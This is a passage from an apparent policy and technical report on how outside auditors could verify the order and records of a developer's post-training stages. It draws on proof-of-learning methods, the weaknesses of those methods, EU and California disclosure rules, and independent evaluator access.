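Suppose two developers start from the same checkpoint and train it with DPO on the same 40,000 helpfulness pairs and 40,000 harmlessness pairs, with one pass through each set, the same learning rate for both and β = 0.1. The first developer trains on helpfulness first, and the second trains on harmlessness first. If both publish all these details except the order, their accounts will be accurate but identical, and nobody could use them to tell the two recipes apart. The models might still differ noticeably, as they did when Lin and colleagues swapped these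 two objectives.

An auditor would need to know which reference model the developer used, as well as the order of the training stages. In the earlier household cleaners example, order made no difference when the second stage used the first-stage model as its reference, but it made a large difference when that stage used the original model. An auditor who knows only that harmlessness came last can't tell whether to expect any effect from the order.

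### The records that would settle it

| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Sequence, dates and length of all stages | To see what came last and how long it ran |
| Data and reward weights for each stage | To check that two orders used the same material |
| Reference policy and β for each stage | To judge whether a stage overrode earlier training or added to it |
| Optimizer settings, including the learning rate over time | To see how much the final steps could change |
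| Random seeds and the order of examples | To rerun a stage and measure the retraining floor |
| Checkpoints from the start, middle and end of each stage | To rerun stages and check the log |
| Responses and rewards from reinforcement learning | To recover data that the model wrote during training |
| Other runs, with their settings and test results | To see which alternatives the developer rejected |
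| Reasons for the final choice, with dates | To judge what the developer knew and intended |

The first seven rows describe the released model's own history, so an auditor can rerun the stages in another order and find out whether order mattered. The last two rows are about intent. Suppose the developer wrote a memo on March 3 explaining that helpfulness would go last because this saved two days of computing, but test results from March 1 show that the other order gave a more cautious model. The developer might have been sincere in the memo, but the test results prove that it had the means to know how the order would affect the model. An explanation written after an auditor asks would be much weaker evidence of intent.

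The list of other runs also has to be complete, which is hard to verify. An auditor could compare it with the developer's computing records. If the listed runs account for only 60% of the computing time used for post-training, the auditor can ask about the rest.

### Checking a log by retraining part of it

A dishonest developer could invent a training log. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a way to check one. They mainly wanted to help developers prove that they had done the work of training a model, for example in a dispute over a stolen copy.

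During training, the developer saves the model's parameters at regular intervals and records these checkpoints in a log. The log also lists the examples used in each step, the settings, and a cryptographic hash of the examples, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters them. To check the training between two consecutive checkpoints, a verifier loads the first, trains on the listed examples with the listed settings, and compares the result with the second.

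*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* measures the mismatch relative to how far the parameters moved:

error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ / ( ½ · [ ‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖ ] )

Here W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the developer's checkpoint at the end, Ŵ is the verifier's result, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a parameter vector. If both runs moved a distance of 10 and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. Small variations in hardware and software prevent an exact match, so the verifier has to set a tolerance in advance.

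These variations accumulate, so the verifier retrains short segments. Jia and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. After one step, the rerun differed from the original by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. After all 200 passes through the data, it differed by about 96% of that distance, even though both runs had the same initial parameters and the same batches in the same order. Rerunning a whole stage can therefore show how the recipe tends to behave, but it can't confirm that a particular set of parameters came from that recipe.

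An auditor could expose a simple lie about training order by retraining segments of the run. Suppose the developer trained helpfulness first but claims to have started with harmlessness. The auditor loads the starting checkpoint and trains on harmlessness data for 100 steps, following the false log. The result will not match the next saved checkpoint, which came from training on helpfulness data. To hide the lie, the developer would have to forge the checkpoints as well as the list of stages.

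For a model that starts from an already trained checkpoint, Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for that checkpoint and for each earlier one, back to a random start. They call this a chain of trust. It suits post-training well, because each stage begins where another ended. But an honest developer's overall chance of passing is the product of the chances for each stage. With five stages and a 99% chance of passing each one, it is about 95%.

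### A cheaper check, and which segments to choose

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* adds a test based on memorization. Just after a model trains on a piece of text, it predicts that text better than text held out from training, and this advantage then fades. The verifier measures the advantage at successive checkpoints to see when the model learned each part of the data. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the advantage peaked on average at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the segment, and Pythia models showed the same pattern.

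The paper estimates that its new tests use 1.3% as much computing as the original training when the verifier samples 1% of the data. Retraining suspicious segments requires additional computing. The test could also help check the order of stages, because it looks for a jump between neighboring checkpoints. It would be less likely than a test of the finished model alone to give a false result because of short refusals that are always easy to predict. But the experiments covered pretraining, and the signal appeared weaker near the end of training, as the learning rate fell.

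The verifier must also decide which segments to retrain. Jia and colleagues pick the largest parameter updates in each pass through the data. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, no selection method then had a formal security guarantee.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, use random draws instead. The person training the model first publishes a hash that commits them to each epoch's checkpoints, and only then learns which segments the verifier will check. If a share s of the segments is completely fabricated, k draws catch at least one with a probability of at least

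1 − (1 − s)^k

If 10% of segments are fabricated, an auditor who checks 44 at random has a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% are fabricated, the chance falls to about 36%. The auditor would therefore easily catch a false account of two long stages, but could easily miss a brief undisclosed stage.

SciCheck has been tried only on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. In those tests, verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as training the model once, mostly because the verifier trained a reference model for comparison. The spot-checks took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

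### How these proofs fail

Nguyen and colleagues note that later researchers found ways to forge proof-of-learning logs with less computation than honest training requires. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes one general weakness, that different examples can produce almost the same parameter updates. A log could therefore pass the retraining test while falsely listing acceptable data.

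Someone could also join two training runs and present them as one, which hides whatever happened in the second run before the join. This usually leaves a sudden jump in the parameters, and the later checkpoints show no memorization of the data from before the join. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* reports detecting such a forgery in experiments. Its method also ties the order of examples to the data set, which helps because changing even one example changes the whole order.

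Its methods would still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. That is a serious gap for an audit of values, since Baines and colleagues reversed a model's preference with only 164 examples.

Reinforcement learning is harder to check because the model generates the data during training, so nobody can fix the data and their order beforehand. An auditor could use saved responses and rewards to repeat an update, but this wouldn't prove that the model had generated those responses or that the developer hadn't selected them from a larger set. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, so the last stage may be the hardest to verify.

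### What open projects release

A few projects avoid much of this problem by publishing the records. The research group EleutherAI released the checkpoints for its Pythia models and the exact order of their training data. The Olmo 3 release includes data, code and checkpoints from each stage of training.

Several experiments described earlier, including Lu and colleagues' work on the end of pretraining and Kuditipudi and colleagues' test of data order, depended on such releases. But even open records need checking. Pythia's documentation, for example, appears to contain an error.

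A complete history of the released model may still leave out parts of the project. To judge why the Olmo 3 team chose the final version, an outsider would also need the results of its trials with other settings. Still, anyone can take a released checkpoint, swap the later stages and compare the results without asking the developer's permission.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI sets out the minimum contents, which include training methods, key design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimize for, and information about the data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable. Annex XI doesn't mention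 the order of training stages, though a provider could reasonably treat it as a key design choice.

The EU's Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance, and its documentation form comes closer to covering the order of training. Providers use the form to give a general description of the main steps or stages of training and to explain how and why they made key design choices. The form's sample answer describes pretraining followed by post-training on human preferences. A provider who wrote at that level of detail could group helpfulness and harmlessness training into one "post-training" step without revealing which came first.

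| Rule | Closest requirement | Who sees it | Does it require the order of objectives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Training methods and key design choices | Authorities, on request | Not explicitly |
| EU Code of Practice form | Main stages, and reasons for key choices | Authorities, on request | Only if the provider describes the stages in enough detail |
| EU public summary of training data | Types and sources of data across all stages | Public | No |
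| California's SB 53 | Safety framework and reports on new models | Public | No |
| California's AB 2013 | Dates when the developer first used each data set | Public | No, though the dates could be a clue |

SB 53 (2025), which took effect in January 2026, is mainly about catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks, and summarize their assessments when they release a new frontier model. AB 2013 (2024), which took effect at the same time, requires developers to disclose information about their training data, including when they first used the data sets. Those dates may not match the order of training, because a developer can use a data set in an early experiment and put it last in the final run.

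The EU's documentation duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission the power to enforce them from August 2026. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk systems and did not change Annex XI. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their model poses systemic risk.

These rules cover the keeping of documents more fully than the keeping of what someone would need to repeat the training. Signatories of the Code promise to keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years after releasing a model. Under SB 53, a developer who redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years. None of the five rules explicitly requires a developer to keep intermediate checkpoints or a full list of rejected runs. The Commission can ask a provider for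 more information and can evaluate a model itself, but it can't obtain a checkpoint that the developer has already deleted.

### Letting outsiders in without publishing everything

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs, predicts that developers will refuse to reveal their data, parameters and settings. Refusing would be reasonable, because these details would help competitors. A developer can instead show the records to a trusted outsider, who publishes the conclusions.

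METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did something similar at Anthropic in 2026, although it studied the speed of AI research there, not the models' values. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team employee-like access because the company considers some information, including training details, too sensitive to publish. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted over eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

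*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the internal data, which included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and benchmark scores for internal models. An auditor studying training order would need at least this level of access, plus the checkpoints and permission to retrain them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they can't evaluate it.

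Access also let METR disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of that report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Companies rarely make structured claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, so it may be too early to speak of "auditing" them. Claims about training order are easier to state in a testable form. For example, an auditor can test the claim that "harmlessness came last, and reversing the order changes refusals by less than two points," and publish the result without disclosing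 the data or the learning rates.

Technical measures could reduce the need for trust. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* suggests running the checks on a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would normally share only hashes, and supply the data and parameters only inside the cluster.

### The cost of keeping discarded runs

A common objection to these proofs is the storage they require. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) notes that saving checkpoints takes substantial resources, and that checks using fewer resources are less accurate. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes. To resume training with AdamW, an auditor also needs the optimizer's two running averages, which add about 64 gigabytes if stored at four bytes per number. A hundred such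 checkpoints would take up 8 terabytes, or about 1,000 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters.

Developers don't have to keep this much for every experiment. For a discarded run, the settings, seeds, test results and a sentence on why the team dropped it would fit in a small file. The final parameters of thirty discarded versions of the 8-billion-parameter model would take up 480 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Full sets of checkpoints matter mainly for the released model. Reruns can focus on post-training, which for Olmo 3 was much shorter than pretraining.

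Deciding which discarded runs need records is harder. Many fail because of bugs, and staff might experiment less freely if they had to justify each attempt to a regulator. SciCheck deliberately lets people explore in private and records only the runs they submit for verification. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* likewise lets developers choose part of the random seed so they can run several experiments. Both approaches can verify a run that the developer chose over twenty others because of the resulting model's values, without revealing that the others existed.

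A workable rule might require the developer to record every run that finished a stage and was tested for refusals or other values. Before testing, the developer would also write down how it will choose among the candidates and publish a hash of that document. If the document gives coding ability as the criterion, but the developer releases a model that codes less well and is more favorable to its products, the auditor can ask about that discrepancy. Someone could still run tests off the record, but they would have to break a clear rule to do it.

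### Who should choose the order?

Good records let outsiders examine a developer's decision after it is made. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that affected people should have a say before such decisions are made. It calls for collective input at each stage of AI development, from the decision to build a system to its behavior after release, including the choice of data, training objectives and fine-tuning. Where the public lacks technical expertise, civil society groups or regulators could represent it.

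They don't propose specific institutions, but they use voting theory to describe these decisions. For example, a group could use a voting method that selects several winners to choose which measures a system must pass. It could then set each pass mark at the median of members' proposals, which limits the influence of extreme ones. They don't list the order of training stages as a separate decision point.

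Voting on each part of the process separately could bring back agenda control. If a group commits to a strict harmlessness standard before voting on helpfulness, the first decision may limit the second, as in List's example of a government that voted on taxes before spending. Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that stages can depend on one another but leave this out of their outline for clarity. They argue that questions about the process itself, such as how much weight each group gets, need a democratic answer too, and the order of the votes could be one of those questions.

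It may be more practical for the group to vote on results than on training order. It could set a minimum refusal rate for dangerous requests and a maximum for harmless ones, and leave the order to the engineers. Several orders might meet both limits and still produce models with different values, so the developer would still have some discretion and would need to record how it used that discretion.
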